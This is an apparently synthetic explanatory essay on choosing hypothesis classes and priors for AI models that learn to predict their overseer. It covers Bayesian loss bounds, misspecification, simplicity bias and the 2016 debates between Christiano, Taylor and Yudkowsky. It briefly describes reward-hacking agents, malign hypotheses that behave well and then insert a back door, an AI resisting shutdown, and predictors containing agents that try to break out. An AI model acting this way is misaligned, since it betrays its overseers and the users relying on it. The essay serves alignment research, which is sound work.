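# Choosing a hypothesis class for learned models of an overseer, and whether it is harder than choosing a prior

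## Models of an overseer, hypothesis classes and priors

In AI safety research, an overseer is the person or group whose judgments an AI system is trained on or should defer to. Many proposals for keeping AI systems under control have the system learn a model of its overseer. The model is a function that predicts the overseer's judgments or actions, or explains them by what the overseer wants and believes. The learning program searches a set of candidates for the one that fits the data best. If the set contains nothing close to the real overseer, more data only increases the program's confidence in a bad candidate.

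Writing the goal down would avoid the problem, and engineers do this for simple tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent improves by trial and error, needs a reward function, a numerical description of the agent's goal. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what that function should be for a household robot or for a car in a busy city. They also list cases where hand-written functions failed, such as agents that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or that quit a game early to avoid losing points. A person who could not state the rule can often still tell a good result from a bad one, so designers collect that person's judgments on a sample of cases and have a model predict the rest.

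### What the model is for

Suppose the overseer is an engineer who reviews code patches (small proposed changes to a program). A system could use a model of this reviewer to predict which patches the reviewer would accept, to write the patches the reviewer would have written, or to infer the reviewer's goal, perhaps working software, and pursue it by its own methods.

In *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, a wiki that carried much early writing on AI alignment, the researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, that estimates the rating a human, Hugh, would give each available action "if he considered it at length". Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh rarely has to give an actual rating, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once. Christiano thinks approval is easier to define than a goal, and gives an example from his own programming. He had written a crude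 rule for choosing between two methods at each step of an optimization. He could instead have labelled some examples "use method A" or "use method B", trained a model to predict his label, and let the model decide when to use A, when to use B and when to ask him. When a model asks the overseer to decide instead of acting on a prediction, the request is called a query.

The reward models behind today's chatbots use predicted judgments in much the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the system then trains against the reward model. A recent related method is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025). It optimizes single actions against a person's judgment of whether they are good,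 in the hope of preventing tricks that take several steps to work.

An imitating system takes the action that the overseer would tell it to take, as Christiano puts it in another essay on Arbital, instead of searching for one with a high rating. This matters when the reviewer, or the model of the reviewer, overrates some patches. A system that searches for the highest predicted rating will tend to find those patches, while an imitator produces them only about as often as the reviewer would.

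Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the person's wants produce their actions, including their mistakes. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the person sometimes makes mistakes but is more likely to take better actions. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the action's reward and $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person approaches perfection. The learner also needs to know which actions the person could have taken. *I Know What You Meant (2020)* proves that, in the worst case, a robot that assumes the person had too many options can become completely confident in the wrong reward function, such as one that rewards spilling the coffee, while a robot that assumes too few can learn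 nothing from the demonstration.

Data may not be enough to determine the behavioural model. In an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He argues that finding a reasonable account of what that person wants would still be an open problem. A perfectly accurate model of behaviour only lets a system mimic the person. To do better than the person, the system has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and it can predict the behaviour accurately without knowing this. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations do not in general identify a reward function robustly.

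### The class and the prior

The set of candidate models that a learner can consider at all is its hypothesis class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why every learner needs some restriction or preference among candidates: any number of functions fit a given set of observations perfectly and still disagree about the next one. They divide a learner's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error rate of the best candidate in the class,

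$$\epsilon_{\text{app}} = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h),$$

where $L(h)$ is the probability that candidate $h$ misjudges a fresh case. The estimation error is how much worse the learner's actual pick does than that best candidate. For a class of limited flexibility, more data shrinks the estimation error, and theorems say how fast. Data does nothing for the approximation error, which depends on how well the designer understood the domain when choosing the class. A learning problem is realizable if its true model is in the class. A class that does not contain the truth is misspecified.

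A prior is the set of weights that a learner gives to the candidates before it sees data. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the observed data, then rescales the weights to sum to one, so a weight of zero stays at zero. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory (2021)* describes a Bayesian who starts out absolutely certain that a statement is false, and whom no evidence can move, as holding "an absurdly stubborn set of beliefs". A Bayesian learner's hypothesis class is therefore the set of candidates with non-zero prior weight.

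### A reviewer who likes tidy code

Suppose a reviewer approves patches that look tidy and rejects all others, a rule the designer did not think of. The learner's hypothesis class contains two candidates, "approves correct code" and "approves code that passes the tests", each with a prior probability of 50%. Under both, the reviewer goes against the stated rule 10% of the time. The learner receives twenty rated patches.

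| Patches | Correct? | Passes tests? | Tidy? | Reviewer | "Correct code" predicts | "Passes the tests" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | approves | approve | approve |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | rejects | approve | approve |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | approves | reject | approve |
| 1 | no | yes | no | rejects | reject | approve |
| 4 | no | no | no | rejects | reject | reject |
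| 1 | no | no | yes | approves | reject | reject |

The candidates make the same prediction on fifteen of the twenty patches, including three where both are wrong, so only the five buggy patches that pass the tests change the weights. If the first of these is tidy, the reviewer approves it. "Passes the tests" gave approval a probability of 0.9 and "correct code" gave it 0.1, so the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 90% and 10% after rescaling. A second tidy patch raises the weight on "passes the tests" to 98.8%. The reviewer then rejects the untidy patch, which lowers the weight to 90%, and the last two tidy patches raise it to 98.8% and then 99.86%. A second batch with the same mix would raise it to 99.9998%, even though that model's predictions are wrong on one patch in five.

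Robots make the same error when people correct them by hand. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from her body. The robot can represent distance from the table but not distance from people, and the push changes both, so it learns to move closer to the table. Keeping track of uncertainty does not help here, because the robot considers only which candidate objective is right and not the possibility that all of them are wrong.

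The learner could also check how well its favoured hypothesis fits in absolute terms. "Passes the tests" was wrong four times in twenty, when its 10% slip rate predicts two. A reviewer who followed that rule with 10% slips would slip four or more times in twenty about 13% of the time, so four errors wouldn't look unusual. With twenty errors in a hundred patches, the chance of at least that many falls to about 1 in 500, and the misfit is hard to miss. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot make a similar check by estimating $\beta$ along with the objective. If the person looks close to random under every candidate, the class is probably at fault. They concede that when a candidate explains the input fairly well, the robot can mistake misspecification for noise.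 They expect this to happen more often as classes get richer, and add that even a rich class may not cover what people care about.

If we add the true model, "approves tidy code", with the same 10% allowance for slips, the result depends on its starting weight. The other two candidates split the remaining weight equally.

| Prior weight of "approves tidy code" | Weight after 20 patches | After 40 patches |
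|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0 |
| one in a million | 1.3% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| one third | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

After twenty patches, giving the true model a prior weight of one in a million is hardly different from excluding it, because the learner still puts more than 98% of its weight on "passes the tests". After forty, the true model has more weight. The difference between a tiny prior weight and exclusion shows up in regret, which is how much worse a learner does in total than if it had known the true model. If a learner predicts with its most heavily weighted candidate, leaving out the true model adds an error every five patches for as long as it runs, whereas starting the true model at one in a million adds only about six errors in total.

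### When every candidate is in the class

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a general form of this trade. Suppose that candidate $h$ has prior weight $P(h)$ and gets a fraction $\hat{R}(h)$ of $n$ independent cases wrong. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error rate $R(h)$ satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

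At 95% confidence and twenty patches, the margin on the right is 32 percentage points for a candidate with a third of the weight and 65 for one with a millionth, both too wide to be useful. At a thousand patches, the margins are 4.5 and 9 points. A candidate with a smaller weight needs more patches to reach the same margin, but the number needed grows only logarithmically as the weight shrinks.

Wilson concludes that designers don't need to exclude any hypotheses. They can use a very flexible class with a soft preference for some hypotheses over others. The running example is a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty that rises with the order of each term. On three test problems, it matched or outperformed plain second-order and fifteenth-order polynomials regardless of the amount of data, because it stayed simple until the data required a more complex fit.

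Taken to the limit, this gives the universal prior, which assigns some weight to every computable hypothesis and halves the weight for each extra bit of program length. If a computer could reproduce the reviewer's judgments, the class includes an accurate model of the reviewer, and choosing a class becomes choosing weights. If "approves tidy code" needs a program 20 bits longer than "approves code that passes the tests", it starts with about a millionth of its rival's weight, and each patch on which only the rival is wrong closes the gap by about 3.2 bits. An accurate model of a real person would presumably need a much longer program than that. A model that needed a million more bits than its crude rival would overtake it only after the rival had made some 300,000 errors, though intermediate models would take over before then and errors would become rarer.

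No one can compute the universal prior exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for everything. Program length also depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection to such appeals to simplicity. They argue that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of whole classes, and that for individual models an appeal to simplicity takes the place of a theorem. Wilson's bound does cover individual models, but it holds for any prior weights the designer fixes before seeing the data, so it favours short programs only if the designer chose to favour them. Whether a short program can describe a human reviewer depends on what human reviewers are like.

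A hypothesis class that contains everything also contains malign hypotheses, models that predict well for a time and then make errors chosen to cause harm. For example, one might predict that the overseer approves tidy code until 1 March and after that approves any patch with a certain back door. This model matches the true one on every rating before March, so those ratings cannot lower its weight relative to the true model's, and only the prior can keep that weight low.

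Even a learner that overcomes these problems and predicts the reviewer's every verdict may not identify what the reviewer wants. The reviewer may like tidy code for its own sake, or may want correct code and treat tidiness as a sign of it. Both motives produce the same ratings, so more ratings of the same kind will not distinguish them. But a system meant to serve the reviewer should write neat code in the first case and working code, however ugly, in the second.

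There are two views on whether choosing a hypothesis class for an overseer is harder than choosing the prior a system uses to learn about the world in general. In a 2016 exchange with Jessica Taylor and others, Christiano defended the view that predicting people is ordinary prediction, so a prior that is good enough for the rest of the world is good enough for them. The other view is that a useful model of a person rests on assumptions about how wants turn into behaviour, which no data about behaviour can check.

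## Why a rough prior is enough for general capability

Christiano's view depends on the claim that it is easy to find a prior good enough for predicting the rest of the world. This claim holds up well when the learner sees how its predictions turned out, and the reason takes only a few lines of algebra to explain.

### What a small prior weight costs

If a predictor gives probability $p$ to something that then happens, its log-loss is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The loss is 0 bits if $p = 1$, 1 bit if $p = 0.5$, and about 3.3 bits if $p = 0.1$. Losses add up over a sequence of predictions, and the total depends only on the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

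A Bayesian mixture predicts with the weighted average of all its candidates. Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that candidate $\nu$ gives to a whole sequence of observations $x$, and let $w_\nu$ be its prior weight. The mixture gives the sequence the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true model $\mu$, which means that $\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(x)$. Taking the logarithm of the reciprocal of each side gives

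$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(x)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total log-loss, and the first term on the right is the total log-loss of a predictor that always uses the true hypothesis. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence is. Unlike Wilson's bound, this one doesn't require the cases to be independent.

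Suppose the true model starts with a weight of $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. The learner loses at most 100 bits more than the true model in total, an average of 0.0001 bit each over a million predictions. For the same reason, a starting weight of one in a million led to only about six extra errors in the example of the reviewer who likes tidy code.

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* also bounds how far the mixture's probabilities can be from the true ones. For yes-or-no outcomes and a weight of $2^{-100}$, the bound implies that the mixture's probability will be off by more than ten percentage points in at most about 3,500 predictions on average, no matter how many it makes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar bound for decisions. If each decision can lose between 0 and 1 point, and a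 predictor that knew the truth would still lose 10,000 points over a million decisions, the mixture should lose at most about 12,500 in total.

Leaving the truth out of the class can do much more damage than giving it a tiny weight. Hutter shows that if the class contains a model whose total divergence from the truth never exceeds some constant, the bound grows only by that constant. But a substitute that is worse than the truth by 0.01 bit on every prediction loses 10,000 bits over a million predictions, a hundred times the loss from the tiny weight. The *Treatise* recommends the smallest class that contains the truth, since superfluous hypotheses take weight from the useful ones. That loss is small, though, because making a class of equally weighted hypotheses a thousand times larger adds only about ten bits. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a class that is too large rather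 than too small.

### Changing the programming language

The weights in a universal prior depend on the programming language, but by the invariance theorem, switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a constant. Suppose a good model takes 5,000 bits in language A. A programmer can write an interpreter for A in language B, and the interpreter followed by the original program is a program in B, so the model takes at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the interpreter. The same interpreter works for every other model. Two universal priors built on different languages can therefore differ in their log-loss bounds only by a constant number of bits.

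The constant matters less as the amount of data grows. An interpreter of 100,000 bits (about 12 kilobytes) adds at most 0.1 bit of loss per prediction over a million predictions, and a ten-millionth of a bit over a trillion. Large language models see trillions of words in training. Over a thousand yes-or-no predictions, the theorem allows a loss of 100 bits on each, while guessing by coin flip loses only 1. It therefore gives no useful guarantee for a learner with a thousand ratings from an overseer unless the interpreter is very short.

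A malicious designer can also make the constant as large as they like. According to the *Treatise*, for any string, however complex, some universal machine can output it from a one-bit program, because the string is wired into the machine. The *Treatise* dismisses these cases as pathological. It suggests calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but concedes that there is no agreed reference machine and that picking the most natural one would be circular.

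### Why errors correct the prior

When the mixture gives an outcome half the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, the mixture loses one bit more, and Bayes' rule doubles that hypothesis's weight. A weight that starts at $2^{-100}$ can double only a hundred times, net, before it reaches one, so the mixture's total excess loss is at most 100 bits, the same bound as before. A bad prior matters less over time because each observation that the mixture predicts worse than the true hypothesis does also raises that hypothesis's weight.

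A rough prior is enough only if the learner sees the outcome and the outcome is the thing it was predicting. Next-word prediction meets both conditions, since the learner can check each prediction against the actual next word. The learner must also be able to tolerate the errors. The bound limits the total loss, but not when the losses occur or how much harm a single error does, so a malign hypothesis can do serious harm without violating the bound.

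### Some preference is unavoidable

A learner still needs a prior. Suppose the reviewer who rated the twenty patches has ten more to rate. There are 1,024 possible sets of verdicts on the ten, all compatible with the first twenty ratings. If all 1,024 are equally likely, every prediction method gets half the new verdicts right on average. Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, one of several results called no-free-lunch theorems.

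Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem has little bearing on practice because it unrealistically assumes that all datasets are equally likely. This amounts to assuming that the data have no pattern, since at most one string in 500,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter than itself. They trained networks on tables of data and on two standard sets of images, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the tables and both image sets, the real labels shrank to well below the size that random ones would need, even counting the bits that describe the network.

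In *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, the economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) argue that a learner needs some preference among theories that fit the data equally well, such as a preference for compressible ones, but that it matters surprisingly little which preference it has. In their example, the rule $2^{n-1}$ and a certain fourth-degree polynomial both fit the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, but the rule predicts 16 next and the polynomial predicts 7. They call a criterion for choosing theories objective if it depends only on the probabilities that the theories gave to past data, and subjective if it ignores the data, as a preference for simplicity does.

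The agent predicts an endless sequence of zeros and ones from a deterministic source. If it chooses among the theories that fit the sequence so far with no other preference, it is right half the time in the long run, because at every step some of the surviving theories predict 0 and others predict 1. If it also ranks the theories in advance and uses the highest-ranked survivor, it is eventually right all the time. Almost any ranking works as long as only finitely many theories rank above any given one. A ranking that always puts theories predicting 1 above those predicting 0 breaks this condition, and an agent using it would be wrong forever if the source produced only zeros.

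A Bayesian prior that gives every theory some weight is a ranking of the permitted kind. The result requires that the agent can consider the true theory, and the agent may take a very long time to succeed. It therefore supports the idea that a rough prior is enough, but only for a patient learner whose class includes the true theory.

### Agents that choose what they see

A learner that acts can lose the benefit of feedback. AIXI is Hutter's idealized agent, which holds a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives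 zero reward forever after the first departure.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the prior can put about 99% of its weight on this punishing environment. The agent then expects less than 0.01 from any departure, so it sticks to the prescribed behaviour as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Because it never departs, it never learns that the punishment isn't real, and the weight on the punishing environment never falls. If the prescribed behaviour were to get only every third bit of a sequence right, the agent would do that indefinitely and earn a third of the available reward, less than it would by guessing at random.

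The same prior predicts almost as well as a sensible one. By the inequality above, its total log-loss exceeds that of the universal mixture it was built from by fewer than eight bits. The agent even learns to accurately predict the consequences of its own actions, and it remains wrong only about the actions it doesn't take.

Leike and Hutter extend the result to Bayesian reinforcement learners generally, except where the agent can recover from any mistake and cares about a long enough future. Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were true. One exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss converges to good behaviour under any universal prior, but on the way it has to try actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful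 or dangerous.

### The prior inside a neural network

No one builds AIXI, and the systems in use are neural networks, which can represent an enormous range of functions. A large network can fit even randomly assigned labels, so the hypothesis class alone cannot explain why networks do well on new cases. Many researchers have recently looked for the explanation in an implicit prior. When a network's weights are chosen at random, it is far more likely to compute some functions than others.

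In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks towards simple functions, using functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and so $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The researchers set a ten-layer network's weights at random $10^8$ times and recorded which function it computed each time. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of outputs.

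They could also weaken the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse on simple target functions than those with the usual bias. A learner that picked at random among the $2^{64}$ functions fitting the training data did no better than chance. The networks also did badly on very complex targets.

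The weaker prior still strongly favoured simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a prior has to cut the probability of each function by about half per bit just to keep complex functions from outweighing simple ones. Even with a $10^{25}$-fold advantage, one of the simplest functions has a prior weight of about $2^{-45}$, which makes the log-loss bound about 45 bits. That prior is too rough for the 64 yes-or-no labels in the training data, but it would be adequate for a million.

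In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues compared a restricted class with a soft preference by discarding every function above a chosen level of complexity. When the limit was below the complexity of the target, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. As the limit rose past the target, the random learner's errors grew steadily, but the errors of the network with the usual bias hardly changed, so the extra hypotheses did almost no harm given a good enough prior.

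*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of this work, reports the same pattern on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), where a wider spread of initial weights also led to more errors. The full Bayesian account could not be calculated for networks of that size, so the evidence there is only that the pattern is similar.

Goldblum and colleagues found a bias toward simplicity in language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions and measured the probabilities that versions of GPT-3 gave them. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the expression, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smaller ones did. Training on human text probably isn't the whole explanation, because untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced simple strings of ten binary symbols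 far more often than complex ones. Trained GPT-2 models had an even stronger preference for simple strings.

There is now a proof for deep networks that the bias doesn't depend on a clever training method. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the data. Suppose the network has width $W$ and depth $D$, and a much smaller one of width $w$ and depth $d$ could have explained the data. They prove that the error rate on new cases after $n$ examples is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

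$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}.$$

For a network 1,000 units wide and 100 layers deep, and an explanation 10 wide and 5 deep, the numerator is 5 million, although the large network has about 100 million weights. This is because a large network can contain a copy of the small one in a vast number of ways, with most of its other weights free to vary. Settings that amount to the small network therefore take up far more volume in weight space than settings that fit the data by accident. The theorem is related to the $\log(1/w)$ bound in that both concern prior weight.

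Nobody could run this learner in practice. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which ordinary training found roughly the same functions as random sampling would, but they allow that the training method may add its own biases. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that go well beyond simplicity. The class is also not universal. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer, the design used in today's language models, spends a limited amount of computation on each input, which rules out many short algorithms that would generalize well.

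### Choosing a prior by trial and error

Designers of capable systems have never had to write down weights for hypotheses. They choose an architecture, a body of training data and a model size, train the system, and keep whatever scores best on cases it hasn't seen. Each of these choices shifts the implicit prior. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that larger models seem to add simplicity bias, but use significantly more computing power and memory. Training data shifts the prior because what a model has learned from one body of text is its prior for the next task.

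The designers don't need to know why a choice helps. Mingard and colleagues separate why large networks generalize at all from how to make a good one better, and remark in the preprint that no one understands very well why many of the usual adjustments work. Goldblum and colleagues recount how, over the decades, general-purpose networks replaced systems that specialists had built by hand for single tasks, and transformers then replaced many of the more specialized networks.

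Goldblum and colleagues calculate, with the same bound that Wilson gives, that a designer who picks the best of many models by trial and error is in little danger of being misled by a lucky score. Suppose the designer tries 100 million models and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 held-out cases. The probability is above 99% that its error rate on fresh cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-out cases.

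The calculation assumes that the held-out cases resemble those the system will meet later, and that someone can score them correctly. Christiano has argued that the prior inside neural networks becomes a safety problem on questions whose answers no one can check, where the second assumption fails. Most capabilities are easy to score, since we can run a program to see whether it crashes or compare a predicted word with the next word in the text. An overseer's judgment provides a score only for the cases the overseer has rated.

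## Predicting the overseer's judgments as an ordinary learning problem

A learner that predicts an overseer's verdicts can usually check its predictions soon, for example when a reviewer approves or rejects the next patch. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, thought this made predicting people much easier than working out what they value. Designers can test short-term predictions of people against reality, so a prior over human behaviour that is only somewhat wrong is probably fine. They have no such test for a procedure that extracts a person's values, and Taylor thought they would more or less have to solve cognitive science at the first attempt.

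The $\log_2(1/w)$ bound limits the loss from a somewhat wrong prior. If the prior gives the true model of the reviewer a thousandth of the weight it deserves, the learner loses at most about ten extra bits. For the reviewer who likes tidy code, that is a delay of about sixteen patches. But the bound only helps if the prior gives the true model some weight. In 2016, Taylor, Christiano and others argued over whether an ordinary learning system's hypothesis class contains a good model of a person.

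### Letting the overseer correct the prior

Christiano had another reason not to worry much about the starting prior. It concerns what he calls act-based agents, which take the actions their user would approve of, take, or want them to take.

An agent that considers replacing its prior or its decision theory (its rule for turning beliefs and goals into a choice of action) judges the replacement by the prior and decision theory it already has, so the replacement often looks like a mistake. Many different priors and decision theories are stable in this way, including bad ones. One response is to find the right ones before building a powerful agent. Christiano instead proposes building an agent that defers to people, including to the judgments they would reach after reflection. If the overseers decide that the prior is bad, the agent adopts a better one. He adds that designers need techniques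 for making an agent defer to people about values anyway, and that the same techniques can make it defer to them about priors.

The agent could still do harm before anyone corrects it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the example of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to save an astronomical number of lives in return. If the stranger promises to save $10^{30}$ lives, someone who gives the promise one chance in $10^{20}$ expects to save ten billion lives by paying. Most people refuse anyway. Suppose programmers who have never heard of the puzzle train a system to predict which actions people approve of. The rule "people choose whatever saves the most lives in expectation" might fit all the training examples well, since none of them involves a mugger. The system would then behave sensibly until it became powerful enough to attract a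 mugger, whom it would pay.

Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* quotes Yudkowsky's more general complaint that saying "the AI will just predict that by modeling humans" may only move the unsolved problems into whatever does the modelling. Christiano thinks humans might mishandle puzzles like Pascal's mugging about as badly without AI, so he would treat them as a separate, less urgent problem. On Arbital, Yudkowsky raised a similar objection, that a predictor with slightly wrong values might kill its users because its learned rule recommended it. Christiano replied that, to a human, "the user would approve of being killed" is a comically bad prediction. The open question is how hard it is for a non-human learner to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain.

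That is a weaker requirement than having the right prior. If a learner gives some weight to both "people choose whatever saves the most lives" and "people ignore wild promises from strangers", the two models will disagree when the mugger arrives, and the learner can query the overseer. Christiano's argument fails if the second model is missing or has almost no weight. It also depends on how the system chooses its actions. In a reply to Christiano, Ryan Carey accepted that rough models may do well on actions like those people take, but expected trouble from a system that searches widely for the action with the highest score.

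### Whether predicting a planner takes planning

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, thought that predicting people was harder than it looked, because people plan. Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, said he had discussed this with Soares and couldn't see why planners should be different from other systems. He expected engineers to eventually predict many kinds of systems without first understanding each one.

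Taylor set out Soares's argument as she understood it, though she was not fully convinced. A predictor could in principle simulate a person's body and brain, but that takes far too much computation. An obvious shortcut is to work out the person's goal and then plan towards it with the predictor's own abilities. Suppose the person answers a hard mathematics question by splitting it into parts. To predict the answer, the predictor may have to split the question too, and if it chooses unhelpful parts, it wastes its computation without finding the answer. By the time it predicts well, it must be at least as good as the person at deciding what to think about next.

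Taylor thought this was clear for a person who thinks for two weeks but much less clear for one who thinks for a minute, who might only need to recognize patterns. She thought weather forecasting probably needs only a primitive form of the same ability, for example to decide which clouds are worth simulating.

A predictor that plans on the person's behalf uses some decision theory and some way of handling mathematical facts it hasn't worked out yet, so its hypothesis class has to include the right versions of both. Taylor's example was a person writing a paper on decision theory. A predictor that can't represent how that person reasons may make mistakes in this case, even if it accurately predicts what the person will have for lunch.

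Dewey replied that an AI shouldn't need hand-made planning faculties to predict planners, just as it doesn't need weather faculties to predict the weather. He expected that neural networks or something like them could learn approximate models of how people think, and that these would be enough. He also pointed out that the human brain plans with a neural network. Taylor came to agree that a network could learn to plan without anyone knowing how it did so. By the end, they disagreed about whether designers must understand planning to train a *safe* predictor of people.

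Taylor's reason was that a predictor can be dangerous when it is fairly accurate but not very accurate. A system might be excellent at planning towards a goal but mediocre at guessing which goal a person has. On familiar training tasks, it guesses the goal correctly and produces plans that match the person's. Later it misreads the goal on an unfamiliar task and produces a competent plan for something the person doesn't want. A system that imitates its overseer would carry out that plan. Taylor expected the predictions to be accurate, and therefore safe, with a very large amount of computation, but she worried about realistic amounts.

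The participants also discussed how many candidates a learner would need to cover such errors. If predictors can differ in $N$ yes-or-no respects, covering every combination takes $2^N$ predictors, but a learner can correct any one of them with at most $N$ single changes. For $N = 30$, that is about a billion predictors against thirty changes. The obstacle is the computation needed to run a billion predictors, not the number of ratings, since giving them equal weights adds only 30 bits to the learner's loss. A learner that can revise parts of a model, as neural networks do during training, avoids most of that computation.

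Another reply in the exchange was that a wrong decision theory is a mild fault in a predictor, and that a design that can't handle it would have no chance of handling a candidate that makes harmful errors on purpose. Rice quotes a concern about deliberate harm, which is that a predictor simulating goal-seeking agents in enough detail might contain agents that try to break out of it.

Christiano accepted more of Soares's argument than Dewey did. He agreed that predicting intelligent agents is hard, and that anything that solves this problem will contain something that picks actions for their consequences. If nobody builds that part deliberately, a search over models may produce it anyway, in a form nobody understands. But he wanted researchers to solve the safety problems of existing learning methods first, since those methods might turn out to be the ones that matter, and he thought Soares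 and Yudkowsky were preparing for techniques no one could yet describe.

### Making every problem a learning problem

The same disagreement came up in March 2016 over a list of research problems. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks what it would take to build a powerful AI that one could safely tell to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It should not paint other things pink in case they count as cars, run people over, use poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or resist being switched off. Yudkowsky treats several of these as separate problems, each needing its own theory. One example is how to measure how much an action changes the world, so that the AI could keep the change small.

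In a comment on Arbital, Christiano proposed handling nearly all of them with one predictor of the overseer's judgments. A user who says "paint the cars pink" would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the system should learn to predict that rejection and avoid such plans. He argued that this turns vague philosophical questions into precise questions about performance on a learning task. He also thought that hand-coded knowledge has a poor record against learned knowledge, and that researchers should leave whatever learning might solve to their successors, who will have better learning systems. If some parts of the learning problem prove especially hard, researchers can then work on those.

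In a comment on Yudkowsky's list, Christiano also said which predictions he was optimistic about. Suppose an AI has to make a burrito. In one version of the problem, the designers show it some burritos and hope that it extends the concept to new objects as they intended. Christiano felt "hopeless" about this version. In the other version, "burrito" means whatever a process that people can actually run would identify as a burrito, given enough time. The learner then only has to avoid mistakes about a definite fact. For the code reviewer, the corresponding fact is what the reviewer would say about this patch if asked, and Christiano's optimism about prediction is limited to facts of this kind.

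Christiano suggested that he and Yudkowsky could at least agree that the difficulty of each learning problem was an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test it "before the mission-critical stage". If simple systems failed, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix them, and if they succeeded, Yudkowsky could say that the tests had not checked the assumption that mattered, because the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. He was not against trying both approaches in parallel.

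An example from Yudkowsky's list shows how a test can miss the assumption that matters. A learner is trained on photographs of camouflaged tanks, all taken on sunny days, and of empty forests, all taken on cloudy days. It may learn to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. If so, it will correctly classify a held-out tenth of the photographs, but it will fail on a photograph of a tank in the rain.

### Planners that nobody designed

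Some of these questions now have answers. Large language models learn to predict text, much of which people wrote while working something out, and nobody gives them a decision theory or a planning module. Reinforcement learning then teaches them to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They break mathematics questions into parts, choose which part to work on, and carry out software projects with many steps. Dewey was right that networks could learn to plan without their designers understanding planning. Taylor was also right that planning well would require a system to decide what to think about next. In 2016 she doubted that ordinary neural networks could do that, but thought that networks with an added memory might.

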